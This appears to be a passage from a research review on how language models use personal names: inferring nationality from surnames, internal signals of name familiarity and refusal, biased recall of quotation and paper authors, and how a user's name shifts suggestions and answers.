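Part of the explanation is that the average combines name cues with wording cues. Half of the invented people had names made for characters in the game Dungeons & Dragons, many of which don't suggest any real country. In an appendix, Saynova and colleagues report results for the two kinds of cue separately. When the wording suggested the answer, blocking attention to the name clearly raised the answer's probability, presumably because the name had been drawing the model away from its usual answer. When the name suggested the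 answer, blocking attention to it slightly lowered the probability. These opposite effects partly cancel in the average.

Causal tracing also supports this. The end of the name mattered more, relative to the last token of the prompt, for name cues than for wording cues.

But the fall was small even for name cues, and Saynova and colleagues write that explaining it would take a deeper analysis. The information may reach the last token by another route, because the method blocks only the direct link between the name and that token. In "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of", the word "citizenship" can still attend to the name, and the last token can attend to "citizenship". The method also blocks the direct link in only nine of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers at a time, so the last token could still attend to the name in another layer.

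Both routes would be more useful for guessing than for recall if a name's apparent origin is available in many layers but facts about the person are available only in some. Researchers could test this by blocking the indirect links too. Until they do, the small effect is weak evidence about how much a guess depends on the name.

### Known and unknown names

A model that could tell when it knows nothing about a person could decline to answer instead of guessing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of this ability in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

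The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's vector down into a few components from a large collection. Many of these components respond to something recognisable, such as uncertainty in a text. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they compared the components at the last token of each name.

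Across all four types, one component responded almost only to known subjects and another almost only to unknown ones. Both components were clearest in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, the "known" component responded to "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" component to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

When the researchers then strengthened the "unknown" component, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects and also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they removed that component from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

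The components also affected retrieval. Some parts of the attention mechanism copy facts from the end of a name to the end of the question. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component, these parts attended less to the name, even if the person was well known. Strengthening the "known" component had the opposite effect. A model that fails to recognise a name may therefore fail to retrieve facts it has stored about the person. This could be one reason why Nishida and colleagues found that models sometimes fail when a question uses an alias, though neither study tested the connection.

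Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model could guess some facts about a subject it doesn't know. Two lucky guesses would put an obscure player in the "known" group. The signal may also depend heavily on the model. *When the Text Is Silent* found in November 2026 that three newer models reliably matched slightly misspelt names to the public figures they resembled. This helps with typos but could cause mistakes about a private citizen whose name differs from a public figure's by one letter.

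### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Its researchers compared the basketball player Michael Jordan with "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't recognise. The model answered "pickleball" when they had it continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, but when they asked as a user would, it apologised and said it had no definite record of him.

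The researchers traced this difference to a group of components that lead the model to say it can't answer. These components are active by default in any conversation with a user, and components for unfamiliar names strengthen them. Jordan's name activates components for known people and known answers, which suppress the refusal. When the researchers artificially activated the "known" components for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

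The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known" components, although the model evidently had no correct title available. When the researchers suppressed those components strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

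According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Recognition switches off the refusal, and the model then has to produce a plausible answer. For Karpathy, it could draw on his field of research. If it had stored little about a person whose name it recognised, it might have only the nationality or language that the name suggests. The same could happen with an obscure person who shares a celebrity's name.

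The evidence for this mechanism comes from a handful of prompts and doesn't show how many real hallucinations arise this way. Some interventions also failed. Activating the components for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to change components far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

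### Recognising a name is not knowing the answer

Newer research has found signals of familiarity in more models, but many models don't act on them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 12 models from four families with 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka applied a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

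For the largest model in each family, a real name received a higher familiarity score than an invented one in 86 to 93% of random pairs. Part of this may come from spelling, because a classifier that used only short sequences of letters reached 79%. The score also rose with a subject's popularity on Polish Wikipedia in the models with extra training on Polish, but hardly at all in the others.

Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer, doing so 44% of the time about real subjects and 62% about invented ones. The other three always answered, including Qwen3-14B, which was mostly right about only seven of 240 real subjects. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split in other models, some of which often said they didn't know a person while others always produced a confident biography. A model can thus have an internal signal that a name is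 unfamiliar and still guess, because its training hasn't connected that signal to refusing.

Gemma-4-12B's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It refused 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. When Brzezinka shifted its internal state towards "unfamiliar", it refused every question about 42 well-known athletes, up from 24%. A shift towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. But Brzezinka applied the shift to every token of the answer, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model normally uses this familiarity signal to decide whether to refuse.

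*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), the study that preceded this one, used a measure of familiarity. It could show that a model had never encountered "Roman Lewandowicz", but not whether the model was about to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

### Some questions invite guesses

Whether a model guesses about an unfamiliar name also depends on the question. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about invented people, companies, landmarks and other subjects. They suspected that models would guess more often on questions where the same simple calculation could turn any subject into a plausible answer.

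To test this, they took real subjects and answers for each of 15 relations and fitted the formula

ô = Ws + b

Here s is the model's vector for the subject, ô is the predicted vector for the answer, and W and b are the same for every subject in the relation. They measured how much closer in direction ô was than s to the true answer's vector. The improvement was large for the country of a landmark (0.94) and smaller for the head of a company (0.62).

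The better the formula worked for a relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of refusing (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). This could help explain guesses from names, since the calculation can be applied to any name, including one the model has never encountered. But the formula may not be the cause. A country is easier to guess than a company head anyway, because there are far fewer possible answers, and Lu and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations.

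They also found that models made up more implausible answers when the formula worked less well. Asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one model answered "Salomon Menuhin". No publicly known person has that name, and the model may have taken the surname from the question.

### When a guess looks like recall

Most of the models in these studies are small or old by current standards. Saynova and colleagues published the final version of their paper in 2025, but the models they studied include GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and Llama 2, from 2023. Causal tracing and attention knockout require access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Both methods also examine how a model predicts a single token. Many current models reason at length before they answer, and could recall a fact or infer a nationality from a surname at any point in that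 reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that such reasoning recovers many facts that a model can't give directly, so tracing an immediate answer may reveal little about how these models reach theirs.

It is also uncertain whether guesses about real people leave a distinct trace in a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) separated hallucinations based on associations learned in training from those without such a basis. When a false answer came from a learned association, the model's internal states largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed. A link between a surname and a country is such an association. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble detecting surname-based errors in their invented population.

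This seems to conflict with the clear differences in PRISM, but the models in PRISM were guessing about people who don't exist. When a model has read a little about a real person, the name may activate both fragments of stored knowledge and general associations, so the guess could look much more like recall.

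## Whose names models recall, omit and invent

When the answer is a name, as in a question about who wrote a quotation, the model has no name to guess from. In the accuracy formula, g is then close to zero, so accuracy is close to k, the share of answers the model can retrieve. If a model does worse when the right answer is a Black woman's name, it may have learned less about Black women authors, have more trouble producing their names, or leave them out more often. Misleading names in the questions can't be the reason for the lower accuracy.

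The quotation itself can still suggest who said it. A model may credit a witty remark to Oscar Wilde because it sounds like him, and this guess will sometimes be right.

### Quotations from equally famous authors

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how well 11 models attribute quotations of 5 to 30 words. They started from an existing collection of 500,000 quotations, in which 82% of the authors were White and 64% were men. In a sample from this collection, White men typically had about three times as many Google search results as Black women. Models name famous authors correctly more often, so a raw comparison would have mixed the effects of race and gender with the effect of fame.

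The researchers therefore matched authors on fame, measured by the logarithm of the number of Google results for each author's name, and left out anyone with fewer than 1,000 results. For each Black woman, a program searched for a Black man, a White woman and a White man with about as many results, and took the same number of quotations from all four. It also corrected for earlier differences. If the White men picked so far were slightly too famous, for example, it searched for a less famous one next.

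The researchers ran the matching 100 times in random order and kept the best set of matches, which has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, with 742 authors in each group. They built a second set in the same way, with 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Black, White, Asian and Latino authors. The two sets form the benchmark AttriBench. In the first set, the groups' average fame differs by at most 0.4%, but individual authors typically differ in fame from their match by a factor of about two.

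When asked directly for the author, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right name for 25 to 27% of the quotations in the first set and 21 to 23% in the second. Six of the other models got fewer than 10% right. In the first set, GPT-5.1 gave no name for about 13% of the quotations and the wrong name for about 60%.

Both leading models were about ten points more accurate for White men than for any other group. Since the groups are equally large, this implies accuracy of roughly 34% for White men and 24% for the others. All 11 models were significantly more accurate for White men, and accuracy was consistently lowest for Black women. In the second set, the two leading models were about ten points more accurate for White authors than for Black authors. Nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

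Berman and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could. Since reasoning helps models recall facts, these scores probably understate how well the same models perform in normal use. Reasoning might narrow or widen the gap between groups.

### Leaving the author out

People also ask about quotations without asking who wrote them. Berman and colleagues had the models briefly summarise the context in which each quotation was written, and checked whether the summary named the author. They call the failure to do so suppression, and measure it in two ways:

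- Omission suppression is the share of summaries that name nobody when the prompt contains only the quotation.
- Evidence-conditioned suppression is the share that fail to name the right author when the prompt also states who that is.

The table gives both rates, in percent, for four of the models. The first number in each cell is for prompts without the author's name and the second is for prompts with it.

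| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1 / 3.6 | 60.3 / 3.6 | 59.8 / 4.6 | 63.9 / 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.5 / 4.9 | 75.7 / 6.3 | 74.5 / 6.2 | 78.4 / 8.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8 / 4.7 | 36.0 / 4.6 | 35.5 / 4.5 | 40.3 / 6.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.1 / 15.1 | 40.7 / 20.7 | 37.4 / 21.1 | 42.1 / 25.6 |

When the prompt didn't include the author's name, all 11 models omitted White men's names least often. On average, their omission rate was about 10 percentage points lower than for White women and Black men, and 15 points lower than for Black women. The researchers claim only that models name authors at different rates across groups, not that every summary should name the author.

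A model that can't recall the author's name has to guess or name nobody, so the first rate doesn't show that a model left out a name it could recall. These models recalled White men's names more often. With the name in the prompt, GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women shrank from 17 points to almost nothing, so most of that gap probably came from failed recall. Failed recall can't explain why Llama 4 Maverick still failed to name 26% of the Black women and 15% of the White men when the prompt contained the answer. It may be more likely to mention names familiar from its training data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

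Listing quotations with their authors in a prompt also signals that authorship matters, so the second rate may understate how often models leave out authors they know. A cleaner test would use only quotations whose author a model names correctly when asked, and count how often its summaries omit that name. In one example from Berman and colleagues, GPT-5.1 could identify Alice Walker as the author of a quotation but did not mention her in its summary, although it named a similarly famous author in another summary.

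### Were the authors really equally famous?

The number of search results for a name includes results for everyone who shares it. An author called John Williams would seem more famous than he is, and the program would match him with better-known people. If anything, this should work against White men, because their first names are the most frequent in the Wikipedia text that Wolfe and Caliskan counted. Namesakes are therefore unlikely to explain the gap between White men and Black authors, but they could explain part of the gap for Asian and Latino authors, since many people share surnames such as Zhang or García.

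Berman and colleagues acknowledge the problem but consider it rare among public figures. To check, they counted how often each name appears in Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The counts correlated with the number of search results at 0.85 for the first set of authors and 0.77 for the second. But Dolma counts include namesakes too, and the correlation could be high even if one group had more mentions in Dolma than another at the same number of search results. Comparing the groups' average Dolma counts would be a better test.

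The program matched authors on fame, measured by search results, but did not match individual quotations. How well known people are can differ greatly from how often others quote them. An essayist and a footballer may have equally many search results, but the essayist's sentences probably appear on more web pages. Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that how often a sentence appears online could matter more for recall than how well known its author is.

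The researchers tested this on 3,188 quotations from the first set by searching for each author's name together with the full quotation. The typical number of results, converted from the logarithms they report, was 46 for Black women, 45 for White men, 44 for Black men and 36 for White women. Black women's quotations were as easy to find with their names as White men's, but the models recognised them least often. This is good evidence that something other than the number of search results causes the gap between White men and Black authors. White women had about 20% fewer results than White men, which might explain part of their lower score. The check did not include Asian or Latino authors, and it used the current web, which may differ from the models' training data.

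Names also affected how AttriBench labeled authors by race. Wikidata supplied the race of only 28% of the Black women in the first set and an even smaller share of the other groups. For everyone else, the researchers gave two language models only the person's name, asked for the person's race, and kept the people on whom both models agreed. A model with no information about a person can only guess from the name, so little-known Black authors with ordinary English names may have been labeled White or dropped. The remaining Black authors would then be relatively easy for language models to identify, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. A manual check of 200 authors found only two wrong labels, but it couldn't detect authors who had been dropped.

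Even if fame is fully controlled, the names themselves may not cause the gap. AttriBench compares people, and many Black American authors, such as Alice Walker, have names from which it is hard to guess their race. To find out whether names matter, researchers could compare equally famous Black authors whose names are more and less distinctively Black.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* tested recognition by giving models a name and asking about the person. Among computer science faculty, men's recognition scores were significantly higher than women's, by 0.085. The gap could have been due to chance in two smaller groups of researchers, and it was only 0.015 among writers. The comparison excluded people whose first names did not clearly indicate gender, including many East Asian researchers, so the study does not attribute the gap to gender alone.

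### The authors of scientific papers

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote 9,108 scientific papers, giving only the title and year. They selected up to 100 papers for each combination of eight disciplines and 13 ranges of citation counts. They considered using the number of search results to measure how widely known a paper is, but these numbers proved erratic. A search for one paper with no citations, "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, returned 49.3 million results.

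A model can get some of a paper's authors right, so the researchers calculated an error rate for each paper as

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

where M is the number of authors the model named correctly, H the number of wrong names it gave and U the number of authors it missed. If a paper has three authors and the model gives one of them and one wrong name, the error rate is (1 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 2), or 75%.

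For papers with at most two citations, the average error rate was above 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% in Claude. The sample came from 1.92 million papers, 79% of which had fewer than 33 citations. In that range, at least 94% of the names the models gave were wrong. The odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations, with discipline, year, title length and number of authors held fixed.

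The prompt required a list of names and gave no option to decline, so a model with no information about a paper could only invent them. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average. An assistant that can answer "I don't know" would produce fewer false authors. *NameBERT* reports, for example, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to answer about 60% of the SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name.

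Even when GPT-4o correctly named at least one of a paper's authors, it rarely named them all. For these papers, it missed 42% of first authors and 71% of tenth authors. It was no better at recalling senior authors, who are often listed last.

### Recognising the right list

Zhong and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to choose the correct author list for each of the same papers from four complete lists. In the original version, the wrong lists contained random authors from the same discipline. In a harder version, each wrong list was the true list with one name replaced by someone else from the discipline. In the hardest version, the replacement was a real collaborator of the first author. To correct for random guessing, which is right a quarter of the time, the researchers converted each accuracy a to (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

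| Citations | Recall without options | Random authors | One name replaced | One replaced by a collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| More than 4,096 | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has stored far more information about authorship than it can produce unaided, and that most of its errors are failures to recall that information. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that failed recall was the main reason 10 of their 13 models did worse on obscure facts.

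When a multiple-choice question asks who wrote a paper, a model can guess from the names in the options. Research teams often come from one country, so a list of four Japanese names may look more plausible than a random mixture of Japanese, Italian and Indian ones. Replacing only one name in each wrong list can leave a different clue. If each wrong list has a different author replaced, the correct list is the only one whose names all appear in other options, and a model could find it without knowing anything about the paper.

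Collaborators are the best replacements because they tend to work on the same subjects and often in the same country. When they were used, GPT-4o's score on the least cited papers fell from 79% to 53%. This is still far above its recall of about 1%, and clues in the lists seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. The same test with papers published after the model's training would show how well it can do from clues alone.

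### A signal before the first name

The researchers also tested whether they could predict failures from the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They recorded each model's state at the end of the question, before it had produced any names, and trained a linear formula to predict the paper's citations from that state.

The formula explained 62% of the variation in the logarithm of citations for Qwen and 59% for Mistral. A similar prediction from the words of the title explained only 13%, so the signal reflects more than the topic's popularity. Qwen's average error rate was 99% on papers that its internal state indicated were obscure, compared with 84% on those it indicated were best known. These models evidently register how familiar a paper is, much as the models in Brzezinka's experiments did with people.

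To test whether such signals influence the answers, Zhong and colleagues took, for each model, 50 papers it normally handled well and shifted its internal state towards the state typical of failures. Qwen's error rate rose from 10% to 70%. But equally large shifts in random directions raised it to between 30% and 48%, so much of the increase came from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. Shifting the models away from the failure state did not help them recall authors they had missed.

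### Who gets the credit instead

When a model fails to recall a Japanese author, it might substitute an English name because English names are more common in its training text. Zhong and colleagues looked for this bias by sorting surnames into 12 groups with an automatic classifier and comparing the wrong names that models gave with the names of all authors in their collection of 1.92 million papers.

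The overall mix of surname origins was almost the same among the wrong names as in the collection. Chinese surnames, for example, made up 17.3% of the wrong names and 16.2% of the author names in the collection. The differences were larger when the researchers counted each distinct surname only once. By that count, English surnames were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common among the wrong names as in the collection, and Korean and Japanese surnames were 1.4 to 1.8 times as common. French and Russian surnames were under-represented. GPT-4o drew on a narrower variety of Russian surnames than English ones, using 1.6% of the Russian surnames in the collection and 4.3% of the English.

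These proportions can't rule out the substitution of English names for Japanese ones. If a model gave English names for some Japanese papers and Japanese names for equally many English papers, the totals would still match. To check for this, the researchers would have to compare the wrong names with each paper's true authors. *NameBERT* also reports that, in tests, the classifier put only 68% of academic names in the correct one of 12 groups.

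*NameBERT* found a similar pattern with its own classifier on the 1,041 name questions in SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 33.6% of them correctly, compared with 38 to 40% on the whole benchmark. Its accuracy varied substantially between name groups, but its wrong answers had roughly the same ethnic mix as the right ones. In both studies, some groups may lose credit because models fail to recall their names, even though the wrong answers don't shift the mix towards another group.

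In the SimpleQA result, English names were the largest group but did not have the highest accuracy, while AttriBench found a clear advantage for White authors. These findings seem to clash, but they compare different groups, since many Black Americans have English names and a White author may have an Italian or German one. *NameBERT* also did not match people on fame, so the questions whose answers were English names may have been about more obscure people.

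Invented names can have a realistic mix of origins and still be highly repetitive. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that models tend to reuse the same sets of invented characters, which differ between model families and versions. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, for example, have appeared as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors, according to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026). *The Ghost Couple* counted 1,655 records with such authors from a 60-day period on Zenodo, an online research archive. Many of these records are presumably fictitious papers, but the study could not rule out that some of the names belong to real researchers.

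### Which scholars models recommend and cite

*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked models to recommend physicists, a task with many acceptable answers. The models mostly named real people, but they favoured highly cited physicists, over-represented White scientists and under-represented Asian ones. The racial differences are consistent with AttriBench's results, although citations may explain part of them here.

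Later in the same series, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 43 models and varied details such as the academic field and the user's language and location. They found that prompts mentioning South Africa led to less accurate lists, while prompts mentioning Japan led to very accurate but uniform lists, dominated by highly productive scholars.

By contrast, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models for papers and found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the recommended authors and real ones. A non-significant result is weak evidence of equal treatment, and matching the real proportions meant recommending mostly men. A model can also favour famous authors without favouring a demographic group. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* found that GPT-4, when suggesting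 references from memory, favoured highly cited papers even more than people did.

None of these studies can separate a preference for certain names from better recall of certain people. Jiangen He separated the two in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) by supplying the names. Four models received an article's title and abstract and a list of 20 to 48 papers it cites, and had to choose the most relevant ones. Each listed paper carried English men's names in some runs and English women's names in others, in place of its real authors' names. The test covered 660 articles from 22 fields.

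GPT-4o chose papers with male names about 6% more often than those with female names when men were the majority in the list, and about 4% more often when they were the minority. Claude Sonnet chose papers with names of the majority gender about 4% more often. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. When the list was evenly split, no model chose either gender's papers significantly more often, which is hard to explain if GPT-4o is simply biased towards men's names.

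These effects are much smaller than the gaps in AttriBench, where GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 40% more often for White men than for the other groups. The tasks and models differ too much for a precise comparison, but a preference of the size Jiangen He measured would explain only a small part of the AttriBench gap, and failed recall is the more likely source of the rest.

### What retrieval can fix

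If failed recall is the main problem, giving the model the author's name should help. To supply it, Berman and colleagues had a program search AttriBench for the five most similar quotations and add them to the prompt with their authors. The closest match was always the quotation itself. When asked directly, all models then named the right author almost every time, whatever the author's race or gender. They still left some authors out of summaries, but named the right one in nearly all of them when the prompt said to mention the author "if relevant".

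A real search engine may return nothing about an obscure author, or a page that credits the quotation to someone else. Zhong and colleagues note that assistants with access to search still get references wrong, and that different versions of a paper can list different authors. Retrieval also helps less with open-ended requests, because the results of a search for leading physicists, for example, have their own biases. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2026), which tested 22 models on recommending scholars, found that measures such as web search involve trade-offs between the accuracy of the lists and how well they represent different groups.

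The newest models in AttriBench date from early 2026, and the three that Zhong and colleagues asked to name authors are older. No one seems to have repeated either test on later models. Those may well recall more authors, but the existing results don't suggest that better models treat groups more equally. The two most accurate models in AttriBench, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both still had a ten-point gap.

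## Whether the user's name changes the answer

The names discussed so far belonged to people in a question or its answer, but a chatbot often also knows the name of the person asking. Users give it when they paste in a CV or want help with an email they have to sign, and some chatbots ask for it. A memory feature can then save the name and supply it to the model in later conversations, even if the user doesn't mention it again. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) note in *Presumed Cultural Identity* that the user's name is the most common entry in ChatGPT's memory.

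A user's name can change the tone of a response. In an example from OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT greeted Jack with "Hey" and Jill with "Hi". The name can also change what the model suggests. For example, a user called Takashi who asks for dinner ideas might get sushi. Finally, the name can change the model's factual claims. If two users ask a question with one correct answer and get different answers, at least one is wrong. Differences in suggestions are harder to judge, because sushi isn't a false answer to a question about dinner and may suit the user.

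### Names and suggestions

Pawar and colleagues tested how a user's name affects a language model's suggestions. They took the 30 most popular first names among Facebook users in each of 30 countries, half of them men's and half women's. They told the model that the user had one of these names, then asked it a question in English about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. For example, they asked it to suggest breakfast foods or good-luck charms to give to a friend. They wrote some of the questions themselves and chose others from 1,935 that a language model had drafted from statements about different cultures. They tried to keep the questions free of references to any particular culture.

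Four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered each prompt five times. A larger model then judged whether each response leaned towards a given country, based mainly on the first suggestion. Responses with suggestions from several cultures counted as neutral. The judge was right on 91% of 300 responses that two doctoral students had labelled.

Models also favour some countries, such as the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, when they have no name to go on. The researchers therefore subtracted this default:

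effect of names = share of leaning responses with names − share without a name

For example, if 25% of responses to users with Korean names lean towards Korea, compared with 2% when no name is given, the effect is 23 percentage points. Each share is an average over many responses, which removes much of the random variation between runs.

Japanese, Korean, Indian and Russian names had some of the strongest effects. For Japan, Korea, India and the United States, the effect reached 20 to 35 points. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini with half as many names, and its answers also leaned heavily towards Japan, Korea, India and Türkiye when users had names from those countries.

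For Switzerland, Canada and Sweden, the effect was sometimes negative, meaning models suggested things from the country less often when the user had a name typical of it than when the user gave no name. The paper's conclusion instead lists Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines as the countries with weak effects. An earlier version of the paper also named those three in its results, so the conclusion probably predates the final analysis.

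Names had a larger effect on questions about clothing than on the other two subjects, raising the average share of leaning responses from 0.1% to 5%. The word "tradition" in a question also had an unusually large effect. Someone who asks about traditional dishes without naming a country may well want dishes from their own, so this isn't necessarily a fault. The name is a reasonable clue in that case, though a poor one for users whose families have moved.

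A few of the questions are closer to factual ones. In one, a user who is going to a wedding asks what food to expect. The answer depends on the hosts, so a model that infers it from the user's name could be wrong even if it correctly guesses the user's background.

### Names that several countries share

Many of the names are popular in more than one country. For four of these names, the table shows how often responses to users with that name leaned towards each country.

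| First name | Countries that the responses leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Mark | United States 10.1%, United Kingdom 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, United States 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

A Canadian called Mark would get American suggestions about ten times as often as Canadian ones. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening, because the responses favour one country for a name used in several. They also describe a notable lean towards the United States for Spanish and Portuguese names, but in their figures Mexico is ahead of the United States for every such name. Overall, about 4% of responses to users with shared names leaned towards a country, compared with 7% for other names.

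The researchers also asked the models directly where each name came from, first allowing several countries and then only one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models included Canada when they could list several countries but chose another country when they could name only one. The figure was 55% for British names and 20% for Italian ones. Choosing the United States for Mark is a reasonable guess, as with the surnames discussed earlier, but it is wrong for every Canadian named Mark.

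A model doesn't always act on its guess about which country a name comes from. For 73% of the shared names, the country the model guessed was also the one its suggestions leaned towards most. For 23%, there was no connection. For example, the model might label a name American or French and then give suggestions with no American or French slant. Testing what a model can infer from a name therefore doesn't show how it will treat a user with that name.

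### OpenAI's study of real chats

In October 2024, OpenAI studied how users' names affect ChatGPT's responses. The researchers compared responses to the same real requests from users with different names, such as John and Amanda. To protect privacy, they had GPT-4o look for patterns in private transcripts and report only the overall trends. GPT-4o and human raters also assessed a set of public chats, and they agreed more than 90% of the time about gender stereotypes but less often about racial ones.

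The study covered 66 tasks and six models. GPT-4o classified name-related differences as reflecting a harmful stereotype in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates. Stereotypes were most common when users asked for a story. Other differences were harder to classify as good or bad. For example, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female main characters. Names also occasionally affected a response's tone, complexity and level of detail.

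OpenAI reported that answer quality didn't depend on the gender or race that a name suggested, and that accuracy and hallucination rates were consistent across groups. This is the most relevant finding for factual questions, but the company's summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain how the researchers checked facts. Consistent rates over thousands of tasks could also hide a difference in one of them, such as questions about history.

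The study was limited to common American names, mostly English conversations and four racial and ethnic groups, so it might have missed an effect of the Japanese or Indian names that Pawar and colleagues used. The models it tested are also old by now. OpenAI said it had added the method to its standard evaluations and would use the results when deciding whether to release new models.

### A conversation in place of a name

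Two studies from 2025 are often relevant to claims that chatbots give different people different facts, but neither isolates the effect of a name. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used whole conversations as the cue to the user's identity. They placed each of 8,011 real chats between 1,396 people and various language models before a new question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. The people had stated their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics in a survey, but the researchers gave the model only the chat and the new question.

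The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. One was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. The correct answer shouldn't depend on who asks. Yet both models tested, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (32 billion), were more likely to give an answer that the researchers classed as liberal if the user was a woman rather than a man, and a conservative one if the user was older.

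For each question, Kearney and colleagues tested whether a model's answers differed significantly between two groups of users. In some subject areas, more than half of the questions showed a significant difference between Black and White users, or between women and men. At the threshold they used, about 5% would show one by chance, so chance can't explain shares that high. Chance could explain more of the results for non-binary users, where 10 to 20% of the questions showed a significant difference.

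The researchers read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated runs to rule out random variation in the yes-or-no answers. For salaries, they used one response with random sampling switched off. But they only checked whether the answers were the same for different groups, not whether they were correct. They also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain. A small influence is easier to detect on such questions, so the results probably overstate how often users' identities affect answers to ordinary questions.

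Besides a name, a chat has a subject, a writing style and sometimes a direct statement of who the user is. Many of the participants had also been told to discuss their values or something controversial, so their earlier messages could easily have influenced a later answer about politics.

### A description in place of a name

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models personas, or descriptions of invented users. Each persona included the user's sex, age, marital status, education and occupation, along with 16 other fields about their background. The researchers asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, such as gun control and the American trade deficit, and repeated each request with 100 different personas. Even if a persona included a name, the experiment couldn't separate the name's effect from that of the other details.

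The researchers used a program to convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the vectors were. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Average similarity ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok-4. By topic, it was highest for the trade deficit (0.92) and lowest for changes in American housing costs (0.82), where there are many figures to choose from.

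These scores measure how similar the answers are, not how accurate. A model that gave every user the same five falsehoods would score close to 1, higher than a model that gave each user five different true facts. Differences in style also lower the scores. When asked about security at the US–Mexico border, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler explanations, comparing border documents to a library card. This made the answers less similar to those it gave adults, although a simpler explanation can contain the same facts.

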